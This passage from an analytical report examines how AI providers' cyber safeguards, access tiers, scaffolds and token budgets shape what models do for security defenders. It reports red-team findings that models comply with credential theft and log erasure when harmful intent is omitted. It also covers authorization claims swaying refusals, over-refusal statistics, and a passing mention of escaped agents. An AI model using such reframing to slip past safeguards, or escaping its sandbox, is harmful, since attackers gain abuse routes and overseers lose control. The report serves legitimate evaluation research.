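Removing the guardrails added half a percentage point, and then switching to GPT-5.6-Cyber added another 93 points. On these requests, nearly all the obstruction comes from refusals trained into the model. But the classifiers may well block the same requests, in which case a user would need both safeguards lifted before anything changed. Testing this would require running GPT-5.6-Cyber with the default classifiers on, and OpenAI doesn't report that result.

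One example OpenAI published is a request for a Mac tool that gets past the prompts protecting stored passwords and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. Criminals use tools like this to take over accounts, and professional testers use them to show clients what a criminal could do. Sol declined in almost the same words with and without the guardrails. GPT-5.5-Cyber also declined, but GPT-5.6-Cyber answered.

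These percentages cover a narrow kind of request. OpenAI designed the test to measure how much GPT-5.6-Cyber reduces refusals, so it presumably chose requests that earlier models tended to decline. It does not say how many requests it used or how it selected them, and it has a commercial interest in showing that the new model solves the problem. Daybreak Blue's 2.0% does not mean that its users can do only 2% of their work. OpenAI recommends that tier for most defenders, for tasks such as code review, malware analysis, incident response and checking patches. The refusals it acknowledges concern highly dual-use requests, such as penetration testing of production systems, which is routine work for professional testers.

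The test also counts responses and not successes. A model that answered every request with broken code could score 100%.

Sol's low completion rate seems inconsistent with its offense scores, such as its 83.6% on CyberGym with blocking switched off. With Daybreak Blue access, it even outperformed GPT-5.6-Cyber at building exploits in ExploitBench's standard setting. Sol evidently will write exploits under some conditions. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but the most likely reason is how the tasks are presented. A benchmark gives the model an isolated target and a technical goal, while a request for a tool that steals cookies, with no context, suggests that the user intends to commit theft.

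If so, testing production weights with the classifiers off does not show how much refusals will hinder defenders, because the trained refusals are still present but the test may rarely trigger them. A defender whose requests sound more suspicious than the benchmark's could get far less help from the same weights.

The newer Astra shows a similar gap. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*, it scored 100% on ExploitBench without production safeguards, but the broadly released version refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. It is unclear whether the refusals come from the weights or the classifiers.

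Frequent refusals can also hide a difference in skill. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November 2026, is a version of Astra trained for security work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks, including those that Astra did not refuse. If that is right, a defender who switches from Astra to GPT-6 Cyber gets some added skill as well as fewer refusals, and a test that measures only refusals would miss the gain in skill.

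### Skill and willingness in the same test

Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) measured both in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*. They built a benchmark of web vulnerabilities and ran eight models on it as agents, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. They criticize current agents for deciding whether to help based on the wording of the request, including the target's address, rather than on what the target is. They want agents to inspect the target before deciding.

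One paper sorts targets into three groups. Under its scheme, an agent should always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems, and always help with attacks on obvious practice targets. For everything else the decision depends on context, and the paper acknowledges that most security work falls into this third group.

In the easiest part of the benchmark, agents attacked 20 simple practice pages. Jones and colleagues first served these openly from a local machine and recorded P, the share of pages on which the agent succeeded. They then presented the same pages under addresses that looked like real websites and recorded R, the share of tasks the agent refused. They define a model's utility to a security team as

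U = P × (1 − R)

Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13% of the tasks and had a utility of 74%. Gemini 3 Flash refused 70% and had a utility of 24%, and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85% and had a utility of 13%. All three succeeded on between 80% and 87% of the tasks they did not refuse. Their offense scores on these pages would be almost the same, but Gemini 3.1 Pro is nearly six times as useful as Claude Opus 4.5 to a team testing its own site. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused every task, so their utility was zero.

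The formula counts every refusal as a mistake because the pages were harmless. But an agent that saw only the address had a fair reason to be cautious, since all the challenges imitated sites from the four forbidden sectors.

A harder part of the benchmark placed realistic vulnerable pages within real production sites. Agents were meant to look around, recognize a live site in a forbidden sector and refuse. Six of the eight models refused at most 5% of these tasks. Sonnet 4.5, which had refused all the simple tasks, refused none of these. GPT-5.2 had the highest refusal rate, at 62%, but it usually refused without inspecting the site. Across all eight models, an agent inspected the site and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs.

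The wording of the tasks seems to have differed between the two parts, so the realism of the pages may not explain the whole change. But the results show that a refusal rate depends on both the model and the requests. A refusal rate for "Sonnet 4.5" is therefore incomplete without a description of the requests, just as an offense score is incomplete without a description of the safeguards.

When the researchers asked the models why they had gone ahead, many cited the authorization stated in the task. In the student competition, the same kind of statement was associated with more refusals. The studies used different models and different kinds of task, so the results don't contradict each other. The models couldn't check whether the statement was true in either study.

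### Judging a request by its content

Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular, would leave such statements out of the decision. They asked three frontier models to search a company's cloud storage for files with names suggesting passwords, copy them and erase the activity logs. The models complied. When a different opening made the purpose sound malicious, they refused, although the actions were identical and an attacker would leave out the incriminating sentence.

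Their framework rates each request on five properties:

- Offensive action contribution is how much of an attack the model would carry out by complying.
- Offensive risk is how much harm that attack could do.
- Technical complexity is the level of expertise that a correct answer would show. An answer that any novice could find through a web search gives an attacker little.
- Defensive benefit is how much the answer could improve someone's security.
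- Expected frequency for legitimate users is how often ordinary users would send such a request.

Security experts built this list by rating example requests and looking for pairs that got the same ratings but seemed to deserve different decisions. They added or redefined properties until they could find no more obvious pairs. In one pair, both requests are for help making a program start automatically. This is common and fairly simple on a Windows computer, so the risk is low, but on a Cisco network device it takes expert knowledge, few legitimate users need it, and detection is weaker. Existing classifications of attack techniques put both requests in the same category.

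The framework gives considerable weight to work that the 2024 models often refused. Linder and colleagues' example of "essential" defensive benefit, the highest rating, is a long request to configure and harden an organization's security systems. System hardening had the highest refusal rate in the student competition.

A developer must choose a policy to turn the ratings into decisions, and the paper's three sample policies give different results. The strictest allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. Under it, a model would refuse to review a company's domain-name settings and suggest stronger protections, because the experts rated that request medium risk. Under the most permissive policy, the model would change a network monitor so that transfers to certain addresses outside business hours set off no alerts. There are innocent reasons for that change,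 but it could also help a thief copy data at night unnoticed.

Linder and colleagues have not trained a model on these rules, so nobody knows how many defensive requests such a model would refuse. They also have no automatic way to rate requests, and their experts sometimes disagreed. The framework applies to each request separately, so an attacker can split an operation into harmless-looking pieces. Linder and colleagues acknowledge this and say developers would need other safeguards that work across requests.

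### Permission that a model cannot check

A rule based only on a request's content treats an attacker and a penetration tester with written permission alike. Much of a penetration tester's job would rate high on offensive contribution and risk under the framework, so a strict policy would refuse it even if the ratings were accurate. The framework softens this by counting the value of an authorized attack as a test of the defences, but it gives the same credit to an attacker who makes the same request.

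Linder and colleagues argue that a model cannot reliably infer a user's true purpose from a request, and that a rule favoring users with good explanations would also help skilled liars. Jones and colleagues give the example of someone who claims to be a Wikipedia security engineer and asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to test the site's new login page. Claude Code refused because it could not verify the claim. They think the refusal was right in the case they imagine, where the user is an attacker, but warn that agents trained to refuse all testing of live or staging systems would quickly become useless to professionals. Asking users for documents wouldn't help much, because documents are easy to forge.

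This reply is convincing about statements typed into a chat. Authorization is still relevant, but someone other than the model has to check it. Campbell wants authorization to reach the model as a signal from the surrounding system instead of as text in the prompt. Linder and colleagues suggest more permissive policies for users whose identity the provider has verified.

A provider can adjust a classifier for particular users by changing a setting on their accounts. To adjust trained refusals, it needs either a second model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, or a single model trained to refuse more or less depending on a signal from the provider. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Similar training could probably let a signal loosen refusals for verified defenders, but the provider would have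 to guard that signal more closely, because an attacker who forged it would get the more permissive model.

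## Scaffolds, tools and compute budgets

Two security teams using the same model can get different results, even when none of their requests are blocked or refused, because one has better software around the model or lets it run longer. Testers and defenders differ in these two ways as well. A team has more control over its software and run time than over a provider's safeguards, and some of these differences favour the defender.

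### One model in several scaffolds

A scaffold determines which tools the model can use, how long a command may run, and what happens if the model stops early. It also manages the context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. The record of a long task outgrows the window, so many scaffolds replace the older parts with a summary. If the summary leaves out a password the agent found in the first hour, the agent has to find it again.

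In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) compared scaffolds on XBOW, a benchmark of 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications. They ran GPT-5 in three general-purpose coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, OpenCode and Pi) with the same machine, security tools and spending limit of $0.75 per application. On the first pass, Codex broke into 70 applications, OpenCode into 57 and Pi into 58.

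Codex's lead partly reflects its higher spending. A pass cost about $28 with Codex and $12 with either of the others, which often stopped sooner when they were failing. Two passes with OpenCode cost about $24 and together solved 67 applications, almost as many as one pass with Codex. A team with the cheaper agent could make up most of the difference by running it twice. The study used only OpenAI's models, which may suit OpenAI's own agent best.

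Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, found that one model solved between 7 and 15 of 33 hacking challenges, depending on which of five scaffolds it ran in. The lowest-scoring scaffold also had a limit of $10 and 100 turns per run, so its result reflects the budget as well as the design. Most of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, which supplies the model they tested.

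A third comparison uses *ExploitBench*, the test built on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Lee and Brumley (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on 41 flaws in three setups: a bare loop that only passes commands and results back and forth, the same loop with occasional coaching, and Codex. The coaching reminded the model to submit its work, wrap up near the limit, and keep going if it stopped early. The table counts the flaws for which, in at least one of three attempts, GPT-5.5 gained some control of memory inside the engine's sandbox, a middle stage of building an exploit.

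| Benchmark and model | Scaffold | Solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW, GPT-5 (104 tasks) | Codex | 70 | $28 per pass |
| | OpenCode | 57 | $12 per pass |
| | Pi | 58 | $12 per pass |
| Cybench subset, alias2-mini (33 tasks) | Claude Code | 15 | $5,122 in total |
| | Codex | 15 | $1,713 in total |
| | GCAI | 10 | $1,279 in total |
| | Mistral Vibe | 10 | $970 in total |
| | CAI | 7 | $727 in total |
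| ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 (41 flaws) | Bare loop | 13 | $51 per attempt |
| | Bare loop with coaching | 22 | $67 per attempt |
| | Codex | 20 | $10 per attempt |

On ExploitBench, an ordinary coding agent did better than the test's main scaffold at a fifth of the cost, so a defender with Codex would get more from GPT-5.5 than its headline score suggests. But the same scaffold doesn't suit every model. With coaching, Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 flaws to 8, partly because API failures ended more of its runs early. A team that puts a new model into a tool tuned for another can therefore lose performance, even if the new model has the higher offense score.

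Specialized attack scaffolds improve results, but by less than their published scores suggest. Dhakal and colleagues compared Codex with the published results of MAPTA, which splits the work between several agents, and PentestGPT V2, which adds a memory and a planned search through possible attacks. On the XBOW benchmark, MAPTA solved 76.9% of the targets with GPT-5, while Codex averaged 67.3%. With GPT-5.2, PentestGPT V2 solved 85.0% and Codex 79.8%. These gaps are approximate because the researchers did not rerun either specialized system and had to repair about 40 of the benchmark's targets.

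A newer model made more difference. Codex with GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3%, higher than both specialized systems. It had a higher spending limit, but it solved 89 of the 104 applications within the original $0.75 limit. Adding detailed security instructions to GPT-5's prompt did not help. Codex solved 64 and 58 applications in two passes with the instructions, and 70 in each pass without them.

Coding benchmarks, where more comparisons exist, give mixed results on whether the scaffold matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in a standard test scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. But METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither product clearly beat the simple scaffolds METR uses to measure the length of software tasks that models can complete.

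*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether three open-weight models solved a task, compared with 2.7% for the model. These shares make the effect look smaller than it is, because most of the variation in a pass-or-fail result comes from the tasks and from chance. With success rates near 50%, two scaffolds about 5 percentage points apart would account for 0.3% of the variation. Token use differed more between scaffolds, with one model using 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one and 2.6 million in another.

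Missing tools have a similar effect. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a test in which researchers took away agents' usual tools for running code and editing files. The agents found workarounds, so their scores on two sets of hacking challenges fell only slightly, but they used more tokens. A poor scaffold is therefore likely to lower scores most when the token budget is small.

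### Success against tokens

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how raising the token limit on the institute's cyber tasks affects each model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, it was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI used the 2.5-million-token limit when it first estimated how fast cyber time horizons were growing. Its network simulations allow up to 100 million tokens.

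Models fail some tasks entirely when the token budget is small. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour network takeover, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts are therefore a poor guide to the results of a team that stops its agents at 10 million tokens. That team should expect its agents to leave a task of similar length unfinished.

In AISI's tests on the same network, Sol succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, but OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 does not state the token limit. The card also reports a second simulation, Doing Life, which has 23 steps and antivirus software on every machine. Sol reached step 21 in 3 of 10 attempts but never finished. Because the limit isn't stated, readers can't tell whether more tokens might have been enough.

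*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, earlier work by AISI and the security company Irregular, found that average success on AISI's tasks rises by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubles. In its example, a model that succeeds on 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points for each. A defender with 10 million tokens would get 2.3 doublings and a success rate of about 17%. The rule must fail at some point because success cannot exceed 100%, but it can be used to adjust a score for a different budget when the tester has published a curve.

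Defenders may be able to afford large compute budgets. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns per run and paid from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for some hard ones. A company can afford this for one suspicious program but may not be able to afford several attempts at every program it runs.

Irregular suggests dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If an attempt costs $10 and succeeds 30% of the time, each success costs about $33, and at 5% it costs $200. Raising the token budget for each attempt lowers the cost per success at first, because very short runs rarely succeed. Past some point the cost rises again, because the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. A defender would want a budget near the point where the cost per success is lowest, while a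 tester looking for the most a model can do has reason to go higher.

### Turn limits and reasoning effort

Some tests limit turns instead of tokens. In ExploitBench, a turn is one round of thinking plus one tool call, and each attempt gets 300 turns. Lee and Brumley chose this unit because a spending limit would penalize models with high prices and a time limit those on slow servers. Excluding price and server speed is reasonable when comparing models, but a defender still has to pay for the model and wait for the server.

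Mythos Preview cost about $204 per attempt, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5 in the same loop. Three attempts at each of the 41 flaws would come to about $25,000 for Mythos Preview, which built complete exploits for 18 of them, or roughly $1,400 per exploit. A browser company might find that cheap, but a hospital that only needs to know which updates to install first probably would not.

A turn limit can also favour one model over another. When OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench with the standard 300 turns, Sol did better and used fewer tokens. With 600 turns, the gap narrowed. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason longer, so the standard limit may have cut off more of its work. A security team that lets its agents run all weekend would learn more from the 600-turn result.

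More turns would probably have helped earlier models less. Lee and Brumley found that the publicly available models they tested usually stalled at the same stage of an exploit, whether or not they had turns left. Because Mythos Preview got past that stage under the same turn limit, Lee and Brumley concluded that those models lacked the necessary reasoning.

Users can also set a model's reasoning effort, which is how much thinking it does on a problem, so OpenAI reports the performance of the GPT-5.6 models as curves. OpenAI plots success against output tokens on ExploitGym, the benchmark its escaped agents had been working on in July, under time limits of two and six hours. Sol has the best results for a given number of output tokens, and the smaller Terra and Luna roughly match GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4.

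A defender can use such a curve to choose between a smaller model at high effort and Sol at low effort. A single score usually comes from the top of the curve. In August, for example, OpenAI compared its cyber models at the highest effort it offers the public. Customers can select the same setting, but a team that uses a lower one to save money will probably get worse results than those published.

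### Repeated attempts need a checker

Another way to spend a budget is to run the same task several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so its chance of success per attempt is about 30%. At that rate, three attempts would give a 66% chance of at least one success, and ten would give 97%.

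Published scores often combine several attempts. Lee and Brumley credit a model with every step of an exploit that it achieves in any of three attempts, while OpenAI combines five. The recommended settings in *exploitbench eval*, a public version of the test software, use only one. If a model achieves a certain step in 20% of attempts, it has a 20% chance of getting credit for that step from one attempt, 49% from three and 67% from five. The single-attempt rate is the relevant one for a team that plans to run the model once.

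The formula overestimates success over repeated attempts when some tasks are much harder than others. Codex with GPT-5 solved 67% of the XBOW applications in each pass, so the formula predicts that it would solve 89% at least once in two passes. It actually solved 78%. Codex solved 59 applications both times, 22 once and 23 not at all, and many of those 23 were presumably too hard for it.

For a defender, it matters more whether anything can identify the successful attempt. A benchmark has a built-in checker, but outside a test the defender has to supply one. On XBOW, an attempt succeeds if the agent produces the hidden string. ExploitBench also lets an agent submit its work any number of times during a run and see which steps passed.

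Checking a suspected memory flaw is fairly easy, since the team can run the input meant to trigger it and see whether the program crashes. To check a patch, the team can repeat the attack and run the program's own tests, although a patch can pass both and still leave another way in. Checking a reconstruction of an intrusion is much harder. If each attempt has a 30% chance of being right and a team asks for ten timelines, at least one will almost certainly be correct, but about seven will be wrong. If the team cannot tell them apart and picks at random, its chance of being right is still 30%.

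Most real checkers fall somewhere in between. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also a fraction f of wrong ones, and the team uses the first answer it accepts. The chance that this answer is right is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p at 30% and f at 10%, the chance is 81%. If the task is harder and p is only 5%, the chance falls to 34%, no matter how many attempts the team makes. So on hard tasks, a team may gain more from a better checker than from more attempts.

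AISI found that extra computing power helped most on tasks where agents could test their own work, such as writing code and exploits. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. Analysing logs and deciding which alerts matter may be more like HealthBench than like writing exploits. If so, the steep improvement seen in cyber tests would overstate how much extra computing power helps defenders.

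### What defenders can buy

Many of the agents in these comparisons are ordinary products. Codex and Claude Code, for example, are general coding tools that a security team can run on its own software without building a scaffold. Other teams use a model built into a security product, where the vendor has chosen the tools and instructions.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and reports each suspected flaw with its type, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested fix. A person must approve every patch. Since August, Enterprise customers have been able to run the scans on Mythos 5 and pay for them as ordinary token use.

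Mythos does only the scanning. If the customer then works on the patch in Claude Code, that tool uses whichever models the organization already has. A weaker or more restricted model may end up patching a flaw that Mythos found, so no single offense score measures both steps.

Anthropic is also working with security companies to put Mythos 5 inside their products. Users would receive a patch or an alert but could not ask Mythos for anything else. This would give defenders some of the model's skill without the blocks they would meet on Fable. But they could not ask it to write an exploit, which is a good way to confirm that a flaw is real.

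Defenders who run their own agents may also have to restrict them. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to run security work in isolated environments without access to the open internet. It also encourages Codex users among them to turn on a mode that reviews actions needing elevated permissions and can block destructive ones. AISI's test agents could fetch tools from the internet, so a careful defender may have fewer tools than the tester, even with the same model and scaffold.

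These descriptions show what a team can buy, but not which effort settings or spending limits teams choose. Anthropic does not say how many tokens a typical Claude Security scan uses, so a customer can't compare a scan with a 50-million-token test run.

### When the defender has more than the tester

Tests sometimes withhold things that a defender has. In OpenAI's version of CVE-Bench, a test on real flaws in web applications, the model has to probe the application from outside, without its source code or a description of the flaw. This imitates an attacker's situation reasonably well. A company that wrote the application can give the model the code, a copy to experiment on and the developers' notes, and would probably get better results.

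Other tests give the model more help. ExploitBench provides the source code, several working builds, debuggers and the patch that fixed the flaw. A defender deciding how urgently to install a published patch may have all of this. A defender looking for an unknown flaw has no patch to study, so the ExploitBench score would be too optimistic. The direction of the error depends on what the test supplied, so readers need to check each one.

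Time limits can also lower a score. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, with two hours for each. A software company can leave an agent working on its most important program for weeks, and an attacker can do the same. The two-hour score therefore understates what both could achieve, though longer runs don't necessarily give the defender an advantage.

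A defender's agent can also get help from a person. Test agents usually work alone, but METR points out that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and often check on the work. Someone who knows the system can tell an agent that it is following a false lead, which might save millions of tokens. The benefit depends on the person, so a small company without security staff may gain very little.

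Offense scores also include skills that many defenders don't need. OpenAI's card reports that in short challenges run by Irregular, Sol averaged 98% on simulated network attacks and 91% on finding and exploiting flaws, but only 56% on evasion (avoiding detection). A team searching its own code doesn't need evasion. It can also make as many noisy failed attempts as it likes on a test copy, whereas an attacker risks setting off an alarm each time.

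In other cases the defender can stop before reaching a complete exploit. In the bare loop on ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 never achieved full code execution, but for 27 of the 41 flaws it produced an input that made the vulnerable program behave differently from the fixed one. Lee and Brumley suggest that defenders use these intermediate results to prioritise patches. A score of zero for complete exploits would badly understate the model's usefulness for that purpose. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025), which covers detecting, exploiting and patching real flaws, had already found Codex and Claude Code more capable at defence than at offence.

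Training a model for security work doesn't improve it evenly. GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses far fewer advanced requests than Sol, but it scored lower on OpenAI's test of vulnerability discovery and report writing. The test gives an agent a codebase with a known flaw and an open-ended instruction to look for vulnerabilities. The agent earns points for finding serious flaws, demonstrating them and writing a good report. OpenAI believes GPT-5.6-Cyber lost points because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

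GPT-5.6-Cyber did beat Sol on another internal test, in which models must produce the most damaging exploit possible in current open-source software and describe it accurately. Teams that have to prove how serious a flaw is might therefore prefer GPT-5.6-Cyber, while teams that have to explain flaws to the developers fixing them might do better with Sol, which was trained to be less permissive but writes fuller reports.

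## What each level of trusted access restores

A security team that wants GPT-5.6-Cyber, or Sol without its guardrails, has to apply to OpenAI. If OpenAI is satisfied about the team's identity and purpose, it relaxes some safeguards. Anthropic does the same for its own models. Both companies divide this trusted access into tiers that permit different work, so the same request to the same model can succeed for one customer and fail for another. In October 2026 Anthropic published results for one model on the same attack tasks at several access levels, and the success rate ranged from zero to about two-thirds.

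### How a provider relaxes its safeguards

The provider vets the customer beforehand and attaches the result to the customer's account. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that an administrator assigns the approved tier to a workspace in the developer console. Requests from that workspace get the tier's safeguards, while the customer's other workspaces keep the default ones.

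For an approved customer, the provider can relax the classifiers, supply another model that it has trained to refuse less, or do both.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the access levels using a request for a proof-of-concept exploit of a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. On a default account, either a classifier blocked the request or GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 built a vulnerable test server and a working exploit for it, which a defender could use to check a patch. When the user then asked to try the exploit on a live website, GPT-5.5 declined even with trusted access, while GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a tool for attacking the site and tested it on the local server.

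OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. It trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be both more permissive and better at finding flaws and building exploits. Because those skills differ from the public model's, the public model's offense score does not apply to the model these customers get.

Anthropic's tiers all offer the same models and differ only in how far the safeguards are relaxed. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, and according to a user's post on bubbles.town, so do their successors, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. The trained refusals presumably remain in every tier, since Anthropic warns all customers that they may still encounter both refusals and blocks on permitted work.

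Relaxing the classifiers helps only with requests that the model would then agree to answer. Let B be the share of tasks that a block ends, R the share of the remaining tasks that a refusal ends, and S the success rate on whatever is left. Then

share completed = (1 − B) × (1 − R) × S

Any response to OpenAI's advanced security requests counts as a completion, so S is 100%. Sol completed 2% of them without its guardrails, so R was about 98%, which is why removing the blocks barely helped.

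### What the tiers permit

Anthropic introduced its current tiers on October 6, 2026, by merging two earlier programmes. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Project Glasswing had given Mythos models to organisations that secure critical software, and the original Cyber Verification Program had relaxed the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet for vetted teams.

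| Level of access | What the provider changes | Work it permits | What it still stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, default | Nothing | Code review, patching known issues, finding flaws in one's own source code, sorting alerts | Most other security work, sometimes including malware analysis and exploit validation |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Relaxes classifiers | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, checking suspected flaws | Penetration testing and simulated attacks |
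| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Relaxes classifiers further | Authorized penetration testing, simulated attacks, exploit development | Deploying ransomware, testing high-risk safety systems |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Leaves the fewest blocks | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion |
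| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Relaxes safeguards on some general models | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking flaws and patches | Credential theft, stealth, malware deployment, attacks on other people's systems |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Relaxes safeguards on general models and supplies cyber models | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development, controlled vulnerability research | Work on systems the customer has no permission to test |

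The entries come from the companies' own pages and from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*. Some entries in the last column describe policy rules, and others describe automatic blocks. Anthropic's usage policy bans the activities in the Specialized Access row for every customer, but classifiers may not catch every attempt. The ransomware entry for Red Team Access refers to automatic blocks. OpenAI's list for Blue dates from May, before the company split its programme into Blue and Red.

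Some everyday work falls on both sides of the boundary between the defensive and offensive tiers. Defense Access covers the validation of suspected flaws, and Red Team Access adds exploit development. But analysts often validate a flaw by writing a small exploit for it, so a classifier has to distinguish an acceptable demonstration from one that goes too far. OpenAI's boundary may also have moved. In May, GPT-5.5 wrote the React exploit for customers with the ordinary level of trusted access, but OpenAI now lists proof-of-concept exploits under Red. A Blue customer might still get the React exploit today, but could not be sure of getting it.

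Defense Access and Daybreak Blue cover different models, although they look alike in the table. Anthropic's tier includes its newest Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. According to OpenAI's help page as of November, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and the two GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards under Blue, and only Red loosens them.

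A Blue customer who selects Astra therefore gets the same safeguards as someone with no approval. They can instead choose an older or smaller model that blocks less of their work. Which model is better depends on the task, and Astra's high scores without safeguards aren't enough to decide. OpenAI says it is working on reducing Astra's refusals for Blue customers too.

Approval also has no effect until someone turns the access on. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default. A Codex user has to turn on a setting, and an API developer can name the tier in each request. If a request doesn't name a tier, GPT-6.1 Terra and later models apply standard refusals, while earlier models use the highest tier available to the customer. On most of Anthropic's products, an administrator has to assign the tier before anyone can use it. A team that missed one of these steps would get default results and might conclude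 that trusted access doesn't help.

### One model at several levels of access

CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage cyber operations under realistic constraints. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on its 10 challenges, five times each, with the safeguards set for different customers. Help Net Security reports the outcomes for a default account and two of the tiers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds the success rate with no safeguards.

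| Safeguards | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| Default account | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 (0%) |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50, at some point in the run | 4 (8%) |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 (68%) |
| None | Not applicable | 67.6% |

Only the safeguards changed between rows, so the experiment separates their effect from the model's ability unusually well. The last row shows Opus 5.5 completing two-thirds of these operations, which is about what a penetration testing firm with Red Team Access could expect. A user with a default account would complete none of them with the same model.

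The 67.6% in the last row must come from a different number of trials (169 successes in 250 would fit) or a different way of scoring, because a percentage based on 50 trials would be a multiple of 2. ETV Bharat says this row represents Specialized Access, which seems doubtful. Specialized Access has the fewest blocks, but Help Net Security does not describe it as having none, and its customers might not get the same result.

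It is also unclear whether "no safeguards" means that Anthropic used a version of Opus 5.5 without trained refusals. The Red Team row does limit how much those refusals could matter here. With no blocks, B is zero, so (1 − R) × S equals 68%. Refusals therefore ended at most 32% of the trials, and only if the model succeeded at everything it agreed to do. The true share is probably lower, since some of the 16 failures must have come from the difficulty of the tasks.

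This is very different from Sol's 98% on OpenAI's advanced requests. The two tests used different models and presented their tasks differently. Relaxed classifiers restored nearly everything in one case and almost nothing in the other, so a customer can't infer a tier's value from its description alone.

Anthropic designed the tiers, set the classifiers and ran the experiment. ENTER.CO's *Claude ciberseguridad* points out that the results are not an independent audit and don't guarantee the same success rate on real systems. Anthropic wants to show that Defense Access stops attacks and that Red Team Access doesn't get in the way, and the results closely match both claims. They would be more convincing if an outside tester reproduced them with new challenges. New challenges would be especially important if Anthropic used any of these 10 to adjust the classifiers.

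### How precise the percentages are

Fifty trials provide less evidence than the number suggests, because five attempts at one challenge share a target, a goal and probably the opening prompt. A classifier that flags the wording of a challenge will probably flag it every time, and a model that lacks a necessary skill will tend to fail on every attempt.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ (rho), which is 0 if attempts at the same challenge are no more alike than attempts at different ones, and 1 if all attempts at a challenge end in the same way. With n trials in groups of m, the number of independent trials that would give equally precise results is

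n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With n = 50 and m = 5, the experiment is worth 50 independent trials if ρ is 0, about 17 if ρ is 0.5, and only 10 if ρ is 1. The value of ρ is unknown, but it can't be 1 for either tier, because neither 4 nor 34 is a multiple of five. At least one challenge in each tier must therefore have had both successes and failures.

The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the true success rate, calculated with the Wilson method, which works better than the simplest formula when a rate is close to zero.

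| Safeguards | Completed | Interval if ρ = 0 | Interval if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default account | 0% | 0–7% | 0–19% |
| Defense Access | 8% | 3–19% | 2–30% |
| Red Team Access | 68% | 54–79% | 44–85% |

The gap between Defense Access and Red Team Access is far too large to be chance. The intervals stay well apart even if the experiment is counted as only 17 independent trials. The gap also can't come from just one or two odd challenges. With five attempts per challenge, the 34 successes under Red Team Access must span at least seven challenges, while the four under Defense Access span at most four. So Opus 5.5 solved at least three challenges under Red Team Access that it never solved under Defense Access.

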